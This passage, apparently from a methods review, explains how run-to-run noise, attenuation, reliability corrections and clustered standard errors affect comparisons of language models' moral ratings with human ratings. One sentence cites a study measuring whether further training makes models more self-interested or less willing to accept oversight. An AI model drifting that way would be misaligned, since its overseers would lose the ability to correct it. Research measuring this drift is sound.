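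The 25 out of 30 figure is weaker evidence of little variation between runs than it seems, because the standard deviations behind it mix differences between statements, wordings and runs. A model that firmly agreed with one statement and firmly disagreed with the next would have looked inconsistent even if it never changed an answer. Marraffini and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the cut-off by looking at a histogram. The results they kept have standard deviations of up to 1.85, and those they discarded start at 2.28. Picking whole numbers from 1 to 7 at random would give 2.0, so the discarded models must have used both ends of the scale heavily, while some of the "consistent" ones had an overall spread not far from random. The models were also fairly old, with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus among the strongest. Setting the temperature to zero made no relevant difference to the results,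 as we would expect if most of the spread came from the statements and wordings.

Schröder and colleagues ran the same queries ten times, so their data come closer to showing pure run noise. For GPT-4o-mini, the median standard deviation across their 30 original items was about 0.07 on the scale from −4 to +4. Four items received the same extreme rating, −4 or +4, in all ten runs. For the reworded items, which describe odder acts such as closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, the median was about 0.2. The noise was therefore greater where the right answer was less obvious, but it was usually still small.

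### One stray answer: the coat

The original item about giving a coat to someone in the cold had a mean of 3.04 and a standard deviation of 2.47 over ten runs. No other original item had a standard deviation above 0.26. Nine ratings near 3.8 and one near −4 would produce the coat item's mean and standard deviation.

Nine ratings of 3.82 and one of −4 would exactly reproduce the mean and standard deviation in Schröder and colleagues' table. The mean of these ratings is (9 × 3.82 − 4)/10 = 3.04. Nine ratings lie 0.78 above it and the tenth lies 7.04 below, so the squared differences add up to about 55.0. Dividing by 9 (one less than the number of ratings) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 2.47. The table gives only these two figures, so the individual ratings are an inference, and the nine need not have been identical. But no rating can exceed 4, so every combination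 that fits the two figures includes a rating of about −3.8 or lower. The model therefore rated a plain act of kindness as almost extremely unethical at least once, possibly because it produced an improbable minus sign.

A test with a single run would have had roughly a one-in-ten chance of recording the stray answer, though this estimate rests on one case in ten, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. With the model's average ratings for the other 29 items, recording −4 for the coat instead of 3.82 lowers the correlation with the human means from .99 to .92 and raises the mean absolute error from 0.92 to 1.13 points. A reader would probably still call .92 a success, but anyone interested in the coat item would have drawn the opposite conclusion about it.

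Averaging ten runs did not fully remove the problem. Schröder and colleagues also asked about a man who gave his coat to someone when it was *warm*. People rated this much lower than the original cold-day version, at 1.41 against 3.09, but GPT-4o-mini rated it higher on average, at 3.50 against 3.04. If the inference about the ten ratings is right, a single answer about the cold day caused this reversal, because the other nine average 3.82.

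### Noise around one judgement, or a range of opinion?

Variation between runs may be noise around a single judgement, or it may simulate human disagreement. The model learned from text by millions of people, so each run might reflect a different person's view. If the variation is noise, researchers want the average of repeated runs, and the spread only makes that average harder to estimate. If it simulates disagreement, the spread is itself a result, and a thousand runs might stand in for a thousand survey participants.

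If the second interpretation is right, the runs should disagree about as much as people do. In the data of Schröder and colleagues, they usually disagree much less. People's ratings of the original items had standard deviations between 1.0 and 2.4, while GPT-4o-mini's standard deviation was 0.26 or less for every item except the coat. People disagreed most about working on a campaign to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners, with a standard deviation of 2.93. GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings of that act averaged 3.81, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

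In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave 14 psychology studies to text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 used in the original 464-scenario test. They ran each study about 1,000 times at the default temperature of 1, expecting the answers to vary as people's do. In six of the studies, the answers to a central question hardly varied (the threshold was 99% identical answers), so the planned analysis was impossible. They called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of opinion as if they had one right answer.

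One of the six was a trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by pushing a large man in front of a runaway trolley. Of 6,842 people in an earlier replication, 17% called this permissible. If the model had been simulating that population, it should have called the push permissible in about 175 of its 1,030 runs. It never did, nor did it in a further 982 runs in which Park and colleagues told it to answer as a person with a random mix of age, race, religion and education. Its answers varied more when the choice was to divert the trolley so that one person died instead of five, which the model called permissible in 36% of runs.

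That last figure leaves some room for the second interpretation, and text-davinci-003 is no longer available. But Russo and colleagues later found the same uniformity in newer models on Reddit dilemmas that divided people. A more basic objection is that the spread depends on the temperature setting. A researcher can widen the spread or almost eliminate it by changing that setting, which has no effect on how much people disagree about trolley problems. It is safer to treat run-to-run variation as noise unless someone has checked its spread against people's answers to the same items. A thousand runs then give a precise estimate of how one configuration answers, but they should not count as a thousand participants.

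### Consistent and wrong

A model's ratings can vary little from run to run and still agree poorly with people's. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, rate the quality of 300 short texts from 0 to 100. Each model scored every text three times, and nine people also scored every text. Apart from rating quality rather than morality, the design is the same as in the moral tests.

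| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | .275 | .340 |
| Mean absolute error (points out of 100) | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Signed bias (points) | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Any two of the nine people's scores correlated at .94 or higher, so disagreement among them does not explain why the models' scores differed from theirs. LLaMA-3-8B was more consistent across runs than the other model but further from the human scores, mostly because it rated the texts much higher than people did. More runs would only have repeated those high scores. With just two models, it could easily be chance that the more consistent one agreed less with people, but both were far more consistent with themselves than with the human scores.

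In moral tests, runs can also agree almost unanimously just because of the order of the options. Park and colleagues asked how much praise a company chairman deserves for a helpful side effect of his decision. More than 99% of runs gave the highest level of praise, which was the last option in the list. With the list reversed, 96% gave no praise at all, which was now last. A researcher who used only one order would have seen almost no variation between runs.

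In one item from Schröder and colleagues, someone finds an expensive briefcase and tries to locate its *key*. People gave this a mean rating of −0.47. GPT-4o-mini's mean rating over ten runs was 3.74, slightly above its mean of 3.64 for trying to locate the *owner*. The standard deviation over the ten runs was 0.18, so the standard error of the mean was about 0.06 points, far smaller than the 4.2-point gap between the model's mean and the human mean.

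## How run noise lowers a correlation, and how to correct for it

Run noise usually makes a model's ratings correlate less with human ratings than its typical ratings would. Psychologists call this *attenuation*, and Charles Spearman published a formula for its average size in 1904. Researchers can use the formula before a test to decide how many runs to pay for. They can also use it afterwards to estimate what the correlation would have been without noise, but this is much riskier.

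### The attenuation formula

The formula treats each rating as a stable score plus noise:

model rating: m = s + e

human mean rating: h = t + u

Here s is the average rating the model would give an item over unlimited runs, and e is the run noise in the recorded rating. The mean rating an unlimited number of people from the same population would give is t, and u is the error from asking only some of them. The formula assumes that noise is unrelated to the stable scores and that the model's noise is unrelated to the human error.

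Under these assumptions, noise raises some of the products and lowers others, so on average it doesn't change the covariance of the two sets of ratings. But it increases the variances. If the model's stable scores have variance v_s and its run noise has variance v_e, its recorded ratings have variance v_s + v_e. The numerator in the formula for r therefore stays the same on average, while the denominator grows.

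The model's reliability, R_m, is the stable share of its variance:

R_m = v_s / (v_s + v_e)

The reliability of the human mean ratings, R_h, has the same form. Putting both into the formula for a correlation gives

expected observed r = true r × √(R_m × R_h)

The "true r" is the correlation between s and t, so it is low if the model's stable judgements differ from people's. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) points out that if one measure has a reliability of .40 and the other contains no error, even a true r of 1 produces an observed correlation of only √.40, or about .63.

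### The same noise matters more for similar items

Suppose a model's run noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the scale from −4 to +4. In a set of cases that ranges from torture to kidney donation, the stable ratings might have a standard deviation of 3, so reliability is 9/(9 + 0.25) = .97. In a set of contested cases, the stable ratings might have a standard deviation of only 0.6, so reliability is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.25) = .59. The same noise lowers the expected correlation by about 1% in the first set and 23% in the second.

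GPT-5.4's ratings show a similar contrast in real data. Its average moral ratings of the widely spread sentences used by Cho and colleagues had a reliability of at least .99. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had the same model estimate how people in 90 societies would rate 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party, and compared its estimates for each scenario with survey means across the societies. The average of five requests had a reliability of only .59, because the estimates for one scenario differed little from society to society. Cho and colleagues averaged more ratings, about 15 per sentence, but that explains only part of the difference.

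### Estimating reliability from repeated runs

To estimate R_m, researchers need at least two runs of every item. They calculate the variance of each item's ratings across runs and average these variances over the items to get v_e. They then calculate the variance of the items' mean ratings. With k runs, noise adds v_e/k to this variance, so they subtract v_e/k to get v_s. If ten runs give an average within-item variance of 0.25 and a variance between item means of 0.385, v_s is 0.385 − 0.025 = 0.36 and the reliability of a single run is again .59.

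The result is an average for the whole set, and a single item can dominate it. In the ten runs of GPT-4o-mini by Schröder and colleagues, the coat item with the stray answer had a variance of 6.1, while no other original item exceeded 0.07. The coat item therefore accounts for at least three quarters of the noise in the 30 items. The average noise variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is too low for the coat item and too high for the other 29. Listing the noisiest items next to the reliability would keep readers from assuming that the average describes a typical item.

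### What averaging over runs achieves

Averaging k independent runs divides the noise variance by k and leaves the stable variance alone. If a single run has reliability R, the average has reliability

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Suppose the true correlation is .60, a single run has a reliability of .70, and the human mean ratings have a reliability of .90. One run per item gives an expected correlation of .60 × √(.70 × .90) = .48. By the *Spearman-Brown formula*, averaging five runs per item raises the model's reliability to 3.5/3.8 = .92, which raises the expected correlation to .55.

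| Runs averaged per item | Model reliability | Expected observed r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .70 | .48 |
| 2 | .82 | .52 |
| 5 | .92 | .55 |
| 10 | .96 | .56 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .57 |

The second run raises the expected correlation by .04, more than all the runs after the fifth combined. *A standard for test reliability in group research* likewise notes that increasing reliability beyond .80 has only a limited effect. Raising it from .80 to a perfect 1 increases a correlation by only 12%.

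### A single small test can go either way

The formula describes the average effect of noise over many tests. In a single test, noise may raise the correlation by moving the model's ratings closer to the human ones. For the five mild acts from the 2023 data, such as laughing at a friend's unfunny joke, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at .66. Suppose another run had changed only its rating of refusing to stand for the pledge of allegiance. A rating one point lower would have raised the correlation to .79, and a rating one point higher would have reduced it to .50. These two results average .64, slightly below the original .66.

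*A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows the same pattern in real data from psychological tests. The researchers drew 1,000 subsets of the data at each lower level of reliability. The observed correlations were lower on average than in the full data, but they varied from draw to draw.

In the .60 example, the expected correlation from a single-run test with 30 items is .48, but nearly one such test in five would give a correlation above .60. A high correlation from a noisy test therefore doesn't prove that the true correlation is higher still. If researchers publish only significant results, the published correlations may even be too high on average.

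### Human raters set the ceiling

Even with unlimited runs, the expected correlation in the example is .57 rather than .60, because the human mean ratings still contain error. With a human reliability of .90, even a model whose ratings matched t exactly would correlate with the recorded means at only √.90 = .95. Raising this limit requires more raters per item or items that differ more from one another.

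To estimate R_h, researchers usually divide the raters at random into two halves, calculate each half's mean rating for every item and correlate the two sets of means. This correlation is the reliability of a group half the size. The Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2 converts it to the reliability of the full group, so a correlation of .82 between the halves becomes 1.64/1.82 = .90. Researchers normally repeat the split many times and average the results, since each result depends partly on which raters fall in which half.

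They can also compare variances, as with repeated runs. The two methods tend to agree. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and models understand abstract words, the two methods gave .924 and .941 for the same human data. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of word meaning, the ceilings from the two methods differed by no more than .005.

The table below shows how the ceiling depends on the number of raters. It assumes individual ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 2, within the range Schröder and colleagues found. The two sets of items have the same spreads as before, 3 and 0.6.

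| Raters per item | Reliability, varied items | Ceiling, varied items | Reliability, contested items | Ceiling, contested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .69 | .83 | .08 | .29 |
| 5 | .92 | .96 | .31 | .56 |
| 10 | .96 | .98 | .47 | .69 |
| 40 | .99 | .99 | .78 | .88 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .95 | .97 |

Ten raters are nearly as good as 200 when the items are varied, but for contested items even 40 raters limit the correlation to .88, so .80 would be close to the best any model could achieve. Cho and colleagues had about 41 raters per sentence and report an agreement of .82 among individual raters (Krippendorff's alpha, maximum 1). If we treat that figure as the reliability of one rating, the mean of 41 has a reliability of .995, and error in the human ratings hardly limits the correlation. Their sentences vary widely, though, so this doesn't show that 41 raters would be enough for closely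 matched dilemmas.

A model's correlation with human ratings can exceed the correlation between two groups of people, because both groups' means contain error and a model's ratings need not. In one comparison, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) measured how much the answers to different questions varied with people's ideology. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at .35, while a model's predictions correlated with a half-sample at .47. A prediction without noise could have reached √.35, or .59. A model can therefore correlate with a human group more strongly than another human group does and still miss much of what people's judgements have in common.

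### Correcting an observed correlation

The *correction for attenuation* reverses the formula:

corrected r = observed r / √(R_m × R_h)

In the example, the single-run correlation is .476 before rounding, and .476/√(.70 × .90) gives the true value of .60. Eriksson and colleagues applied the correction to everyday norms, which are close to moral judgements. To estimate reliability, they split the survey respondents into halves and compared the average of each model's first two answers with the average of its third and fourth. They then used Spearman-Brown to project the model's reliability to five answers. They corrected the correlation for each scenario before averaging over scenarios.

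| Model | Observed r | Reliability of five answers | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .27 | .77 | .32 |
| GPT-5.4 | .24 | .59 | .33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .23 | .94 | .26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .33 | .76 | .40 |

The correction raises GPT-5.4's correlation the most, because its answers were the noisiest. Before correction, GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5 and almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6. Afterwards, it scores slightly above GPT-5 and clearly above Claude. The main finding still holds, because even .40 is a weak correlation. Noise in the answers and in the survey therefore explains only a small part of the models' failure to identify which societies are stricter about a given behaviour.

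Whether GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5 depends on how someone plans to use the model. The corrected value describes an average over unlimited answers. If a researcher will ask the model only once per item, each answer will include run noise, so the researcher should correct only for the human error. In the .60 example, this raises .476 to .50, an estimate of how well a single run would predict the ratings of a very large group. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies correlations between personality scales, also corrects only the human side, on the ground that the model has no equivalent of a human subject's measurement error. That reason doesn't apply to moral tests with repeated runs, because researchers can measure the model's noise directly.

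### When the correction misleads

A corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, discusses a published correlation of .57 between two questionnaires with reliabilities of .56 and .55. Dividing .57 by √(.56 × .55) gives 1.03. When the tests are noisy, chance can move the corrected value much further from the true one. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation, based on realistic values from tests of self-control, in which the true correlation was .80 and the corrected values ranged from .38 to 1.72. Capping such values at 1 makes them look acceptable without making them more accurate.

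The correction raises the estimate, but it also widens the confidence interval by the same factor. With 30 items and an observed r of .48, the 95% interval runs from about .14 to .72. Dividing both ends by .79, the square root of .70 × .90, gives .18 to .90.

For the same reason, the correction can't make a non-significant result significant. With 30 items, an observed r of .30 falls short of the .36 needed for significance. Its corrected value is .38, but comparing that with .36 would be a mistake, because the threshold needs the same correction, which raises it to .45. More runs in a new test can help, because they remove noise from the data and so reduce the number of items needed to detect a given true correlation.

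Dividing both ends of the interval by the same number treats the reliabilities as known, although researchers have to estimate them too. Moss adds a term for this uncertainty. If S_r, S_m and S_h are the standard errors of the correlation and the two reliabilities, the variance of the corrected correlation is

[S_r² + (r²/4) × (S_m²/R_m² + S_h²/R_h²)] / (R_m × R_h)

In the .60 example with 30 items, standard errors of .10 for the model's reliability and .04 for the human one raise the standard error of the corrected value only from .18 to .19. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of items. Uncertainty in the reliabilities matters more when reliabilities are low and correlations are high. In Moss's example, with r = .60, two reliabilities of .50 and each estimate based on 100 people, including it moves the lower end of the interval from .95 to .84. Moss also advises checking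 that scores don't pile up at the ends of the scale. They often do in sets of obviously good and bad acts, so even the wider interval may be too narrow for those sets.

When reliability is low, a poor estimate of it can greatly change the corrected correlation. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares a model's judgements with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. Ratings from two halves of the workers correlated at only .049, which gives a reliability of .093 for the full group and a ceiling of about .30. But the reported interval for the correlation between halves runs from .010 to .087, so the ceiling could be anywhere from .14 to .40. Correcting an observed correlation of .10 could then give anything from .25 to .71. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference*, reliabilities estimated from very short questionnaires were too low, so the correction raised the human correlations too much.

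*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that measurement error can raise a correlation as well as lower it, and that Spearman's formula holds only for uncorrelated errors added to the scores. People's errors and the model's could be related if both rated the same list in the same order, and a shocking item made both more lenient about the next one. The model's training text might also include the published ratings, in which case the model could reproduce the errors of that group of raters. If the two sets of errors in the .60 example correlated at .5, the expected single-run correlation would rise from .48 to .56, and the "corrected" value would be .71.

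Errors that recur in every run count as part of the stable score, so the correction does not remove them. In the simulated data in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), models gave longer answers higher scores than human raters did. The models' scores were highly reliable and agreed well with the human scores, but the bias was not visible in either figure. GPT-4o-mini's high rating for someone who tries to find the key to a briefcase is the same kind of error, since it barely changed over ten runs.

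It is safer to use the formula to check whether noise could account for a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) tested whether irrelevant text in a prompt affects different models on the same questions, and found correlations between models near zero. The reliability of each model's results was at least .75 on one large set of questions, so a true correlation of .30 should still have appeared as .22 or more. The researchers could therefore rule out noise as the whole explanation without knowing the exact true correlation.

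### Do the objections to classical test theory apply?

The idea that a rating is a stable score plus noise comes from *classical test theory*, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires. Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that some of its statistics appear to describe a model but actually describe the material the model scores. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, check constructed answers to science questions against ten-point checklists. Zhu knew the correct verdict on every point. On the 180 answers for which the model gave usable output, 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong.

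One of the statistics, KR-20, measures how consistently the ten points rank the answers. It was .522 for the model's verdicts and .523 for the correct ones, so it did not reveal the model's mistakes. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from .01 to .68.

Reliability depends on the material just as much in moral tests, which is why the same run noise gives a reliability of .97 for varied items and .59 for contested ones. Researchers should report the spread of the ratings beside any reliability, and a fixed pass mark such as .70 is weak evidence about a model unless the items are the same. KR-20's failure to detect the model's own errors applies only in part. Zhu's model scored each answer once, whereas repeated runs let researchers measure the variance from run noise separately.

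Zhu's other two objections concern decisions with a pass mark. The *dependability index* compares squared distances from the pass mark, and was only .54 to .68 for verdicts that were entirely correct. *Livingston-Lewis accuracy* estimates whether an answer would still pass or fail with other checklist points from the same field, and was .75 to .85 for the correct verdicts. Neither statistic measures the share of decisions that the model gets right. These objections don't affect the attenuation formula, because a correlation has no pass mark. They would matter if someone turned moral ratings into verdicts of "wrong" and "acceptable" and used one of these statistics to estimate how often the model agrees with people. Comparing the verdicts directly would measure that agreement.

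Zhu's warning about repeated runs is more important here. Runs with the same prompt measure only the noise under that prompt, so they can't show whether a different wording would change the ratings. Zhu's experiment used one model and answers to only 13 questions, but this point follows from the design, not the results. It also helps reconcile the near-perfect reliabilities of Cho and colleagues with Lin's judgement that many measurements of language models fall well below the .70 to .90 common for human questionnaires. Lin counts changes in wording and answer format as sources of unreliability, while Cho and colleagues kept the instructions the same and varied only the accompanying sentences.

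## Why more runs cannot replace more items

Asking a model about each scenario many times does little to make up for a short list of scenarios. The extra requests are cheap, and averaging over runs removes run noise from the model's ratings, but an average such as the signed bias becomes only slightly more precise. In the example below, a test with 12 items and 50 runs of each (600 answers) is less precise than a test with 24 items and one run of each (24 answers).

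### What extra runs leave untouched

The gap between a model's rating and the human mean rating differs from item to item. GPT-3.5 rated the torture of cats within 0.3 points of the human mean, but it rated the soldier with the grenade more than three points too low. The average gap therefore depends on which items the researchers happened to choose, as well as on run noise. Miller combines the two in one formula:

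variance of the average = (v_b + v_e/K) / n

Here n is the number of items and K is the number of runs per item. The variance between items, v_b, is the variance the gaps would have if each were based on unlimited runs. The run variance, v_e, is the variance of an item's rating across runs, averaged over items. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

Adding items shrinks both terms, because each new item has its own gap and run noise, while adding runs shrinks only v_e/K. Asking about the soldier a fiftieth time gives a more precise estimate of how the model rates him, but no information about how it rates lies or thefts. Errors in the human mean ratings also belong to v_b, since researchers compare every run on an item with the same recorded mean.

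Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.0 between items and 0.5 between runs. With 12 items and 50 runs, the standard error of the average gap is √[(1 + 0.25/50)/12] = 0.29.

| Items | Runs per item | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 0.29 |
| 12 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.29 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 0.29 |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 0.23 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 0.05 |

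Three extra items reduce uncertainty here as much as unlimited extra runs would. Correlations differ slightly, because run noise lowers them as well as making them less certain. But the width of a correlation's interval also depends mainly on the number of items.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both terms for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. Unlimited runs could have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one. The models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little run noise to remove. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 and expect more run noise at higher temperatures.

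### Counting answers as items

The most damaging mistake is to treat the 600 answers as 600 independent observations. Their overall standard deviation is √1.25 = 1.12, and dividing by √600 gives a standard error of 0.05 instead of the correct 0.29. If the model's average rating is 0.30 points above the human average, the 95% interval based on the smaller error runs from 0.21 to 0.39, which seems to prove that the model is too lenient. The correct interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.87, and adjusting for having only 12 items makes it slightly wider.

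If the model's true average bias is zero, the wrong calculation will still show a significant bias in about three tests out of four, instead of one in twenty. With five runs per item, the rate would be about one in three. More runs make the mistake worse because they shrink the incorrect standard error but barely change the correct one. Huang's 1.35 million calls, for instance, cover at most 18 dilemmas.

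The size of the error follows from how alike the answers to one item are. If ρ is the share of the variance that lies between items, the wrong standard error is too small by a factor of

√[1 + (K − 1)ρ]

In the example, ρ is 1/1.25 = .80, so the factor is √(1 + 49 × .80) = 6.3. In Zhou and colleagues' programming data, which had five runs per problem, the factor was about 2. After correcting the intervals, they could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

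Researchers can avoid the mistake by first averaging each item's runs, then dividing the standard deviation of the 12 item averages by √12. The resulting standard error includes the run noise left after averaging, so they don't need to estimate that noise separately.

### These items, or all items like them

The standard error of 0.29 measures how far the average might move if researchers had chosen 12 other items of the same kind. For a conclusion about these 12 items alone, run noise is the only source of error, and the standard error is 0.5/√600 = 0.02. The figure of 0.05 is therefore far too small for acts in general and more than twice as large as it should be for the 12 acts in the test. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in pooled intervals, which were about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set.

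Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to them. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A paper that reports only "a significant difference" therefore leaves out which kind of accuracy differs.

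Sometimes people need a conclusion about a fixed set of items. A hospital might want to know how a model judges the twelve situations in its own ethics code, and a developer might want to know whether an update changed the ratings of a standard list. In the hospital's case, the human mean ratings still contain error. If each mean has a standard error of 0.3 and the errors are independent, they add about 0.09 to the uncertainty of the average over the twelve situations, several times more than the run noise adds.

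Most moral tests are meant to support the wider conclusion, about "all such items", but that population is partly hypothetical. Researchers usually write their scenarios or take them from earlier papers, rather than drawing them at random from a list of every moral situation. The formula therefore describes what would happen if the same people assembled another set in the same way. A precise result for scenarios from five psychology papers may not hold for the questions that users ask.

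Keller and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method, the *generalized linear mixed model*, on results from 22 language models. It estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency in repeated answers to the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. According to NIST, performance varied more between questions in the table set, while answers to the same question were less consistent in the logic set. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic set, and extra questions would help more with the table set.

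### Items that come in groups

Runs of one item form a *cluster*, a group of observations that are not independent. Items can form clusters too. Four versions of one scenario probably produce similar gaps between the model's judgements and human ratings, so they provide less information than four unrelated scenarios.

A *clustered standard error* allows for this. For each cluster, researchers add up the differences between its items' gaps and the overall average gap, then square the sum. They add these squares over all clusters, take the square root and divide by n:

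clustered standard error = √[Σ_clusters (Σ_items (d − d̄))²] / n

Here d is an item's gap and d̄ is the average of all n gaps. If the gaps in a cluster fall on the same side of the average, their differences from it add up before being squared, and the standard error grows. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on real tests of Anthropic's models. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on a test that translates each mathematics question into several languages. On another reading test it was only 1.10 times as large, so grouping does not always matter much.

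The 68 sentences that Cho and colleagues used, 17 actions in four grammatical versions each, are a good case for moral tests. People's moral judgements barely responded to the grammatical errors. Three versions of donating a kidney to a stranger had means of 9.05, 9.53 and 8.66, and three versions of selling fake cancer medicine had means between −8.14 and −9.20. If m is the number of items per cluster and ρ the share of variance that lies between clusters, the number of independent items that would give the same precision is

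effective number of items = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For the moral ratings themselves, ρ is close to 1, so the 68 sentences provide about as much information as 17 independent items. For the gap between model and human ratings, the equivalent number depends on how similar the gaps are across the four versions. It would be 27 if ρ were .50, and 68 only if the gaps were uncorrelated across versions.

The difference affects one of the study's smaller results. Cho and colleagues tested whether models give immoral sentences lower marks for grammar. They treated the 68 sentences as separate items, although morality varies only between the 17 actions. For Qwen2.5 7B, the F statistic was 4.35, just above the 4.0 needed for significance. With 17 actions the threshold is about 4.5, so even an unchanged F would fall short. Gemma-3 27B's F of 21.59 would still be significant after division by four, which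 is roughly the largest correction that clusters of four can require.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how drawing many problems from few sources affects a test's reliability. The problems came from school mathematics templates, which produce variants by changing details such as names and numbers. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. The standard deviation was 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten variants each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about the same width in both cases, but they contained the model's score on the full set of problems 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% of the time with ten.

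Clustered methods do not fully solve this when there are few clusters, because a few clusters give too little information about how much clusters differ. A common method is the *cluster bootstrap*, which draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, recalculates the average and repeats this many times to see how much the average varies. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that does this both for related items and for repeated answers to one item. In Qiu's mathematics data, 95% intervals from a cluster bootstrap contained the true value 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. On a programming test with tasks from only two software projects, they contained it 53% of the time.

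Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same test or a pilot with at least 15 sources, and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of √[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. For single-answer scores, this brought the success rate on the concentrated tests back to between 93% and 98%. ρ varies greatly between kinds of source. It was .74 for the templates, so using ten variants per template instead of five would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. It was about .04 for the software projects, where 40 tasks from two projects gave as much information as about 26 drawn at random. In this respect, reworded versions of one dilemma are probably like variants of one template, and different dilemmas about medicine like tasks from one software project.

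### Comparing two models item by item

Extra runs help much more when researchers compare two models to see which is closer to people or which is harsher. Both models rate the same items, so researchers can subtract one model's rating from the other's on each item and average the differences. For the signed bias, this cancels the human mean ratings and their errors. Any effect an item has on both models alike also cancels.

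Suppose each model has the same standard deviations as before, 1.0 between items and 0.5 between runs, and the two models' gaps correlate at .90 across the 12 items. The difference between their biases then has these standard errors.

| Method | One run per item | Ten runs per item |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate averages | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Differences item by item | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Ten runs reduce the standard error by about 10% when researchers compare separate averages, but by 40% when they compare item by item. Comparing item by item removes the shared differences between items, so run noise makes up most of the remaining variation.

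Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared more than 100,000 pairs of models item by item and found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise, at least on tests with right answers. One of Wang's examples is a set of 164 programming questions on which models score about 50%. When two models' scores are compared separately, they must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Comparing question by question reduces this to 8 points, and so does averaging over many answers. Doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

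The gain may be smaller for moral ratings, since recent models' ratings vary little from run to run on clear cases. It also depends on whether the same items are difficult for both models. If the two models' moral judgements were quite different, less of the variation between items would cancel out when they are compared.

### Testing a model against itself

Before attributing a difference to the model or the prompt, researchers can estimate the noise by running the same configuration twice and comparing the results as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. In the 12-item example, two single-run tests of one model would typically differ in bias by √(2 × 0.25/12) = 0.20 points. A difference of 0.20 between two prompts, each run once, would therefore be no larger than noise alone typically produces.

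Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used this check in a study of whether further training makes models more self-interested or less willing to accept oversight. The self-interest test had 30 questions in six wordings each, which Kaplan counted as 30 independent items, not 180. Each of 40 configurations answered everything twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases. This matches the 5% expected by chance, so the intervals accounted for run noise correctly.

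A team that already has ten runs can compare the first five with the last five. The two halves must not share answers, because Wang shows that comparing a set of answers with itself makes the noise look too small. Collecting the halves in separate sessions also helps, because Kaplan found that an unmodified model's results differed by up to about 3 points between servers, which two samples from one server could not have revealed.

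Repeating a test with the same items cannot show how much the result would change with other items. Error bars based on the spread of total scores over several runs have the same limitation. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks with fewer than 100 questions, for basing its confidence intervals only on variation between runs.

### How many runs to pay for

Miller's rule is to increase the number of runs per question, K, until v_e/K is much smaller than v_b. In his worked example, each answer is either right or wrong, and the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions (v_b) is then 1/12 and the average run variance (v_e) is 1/6, so the total variance with one run is 1/4.

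| Runs per question | Reduction in variance | Narrower interval |
|---|---|---|
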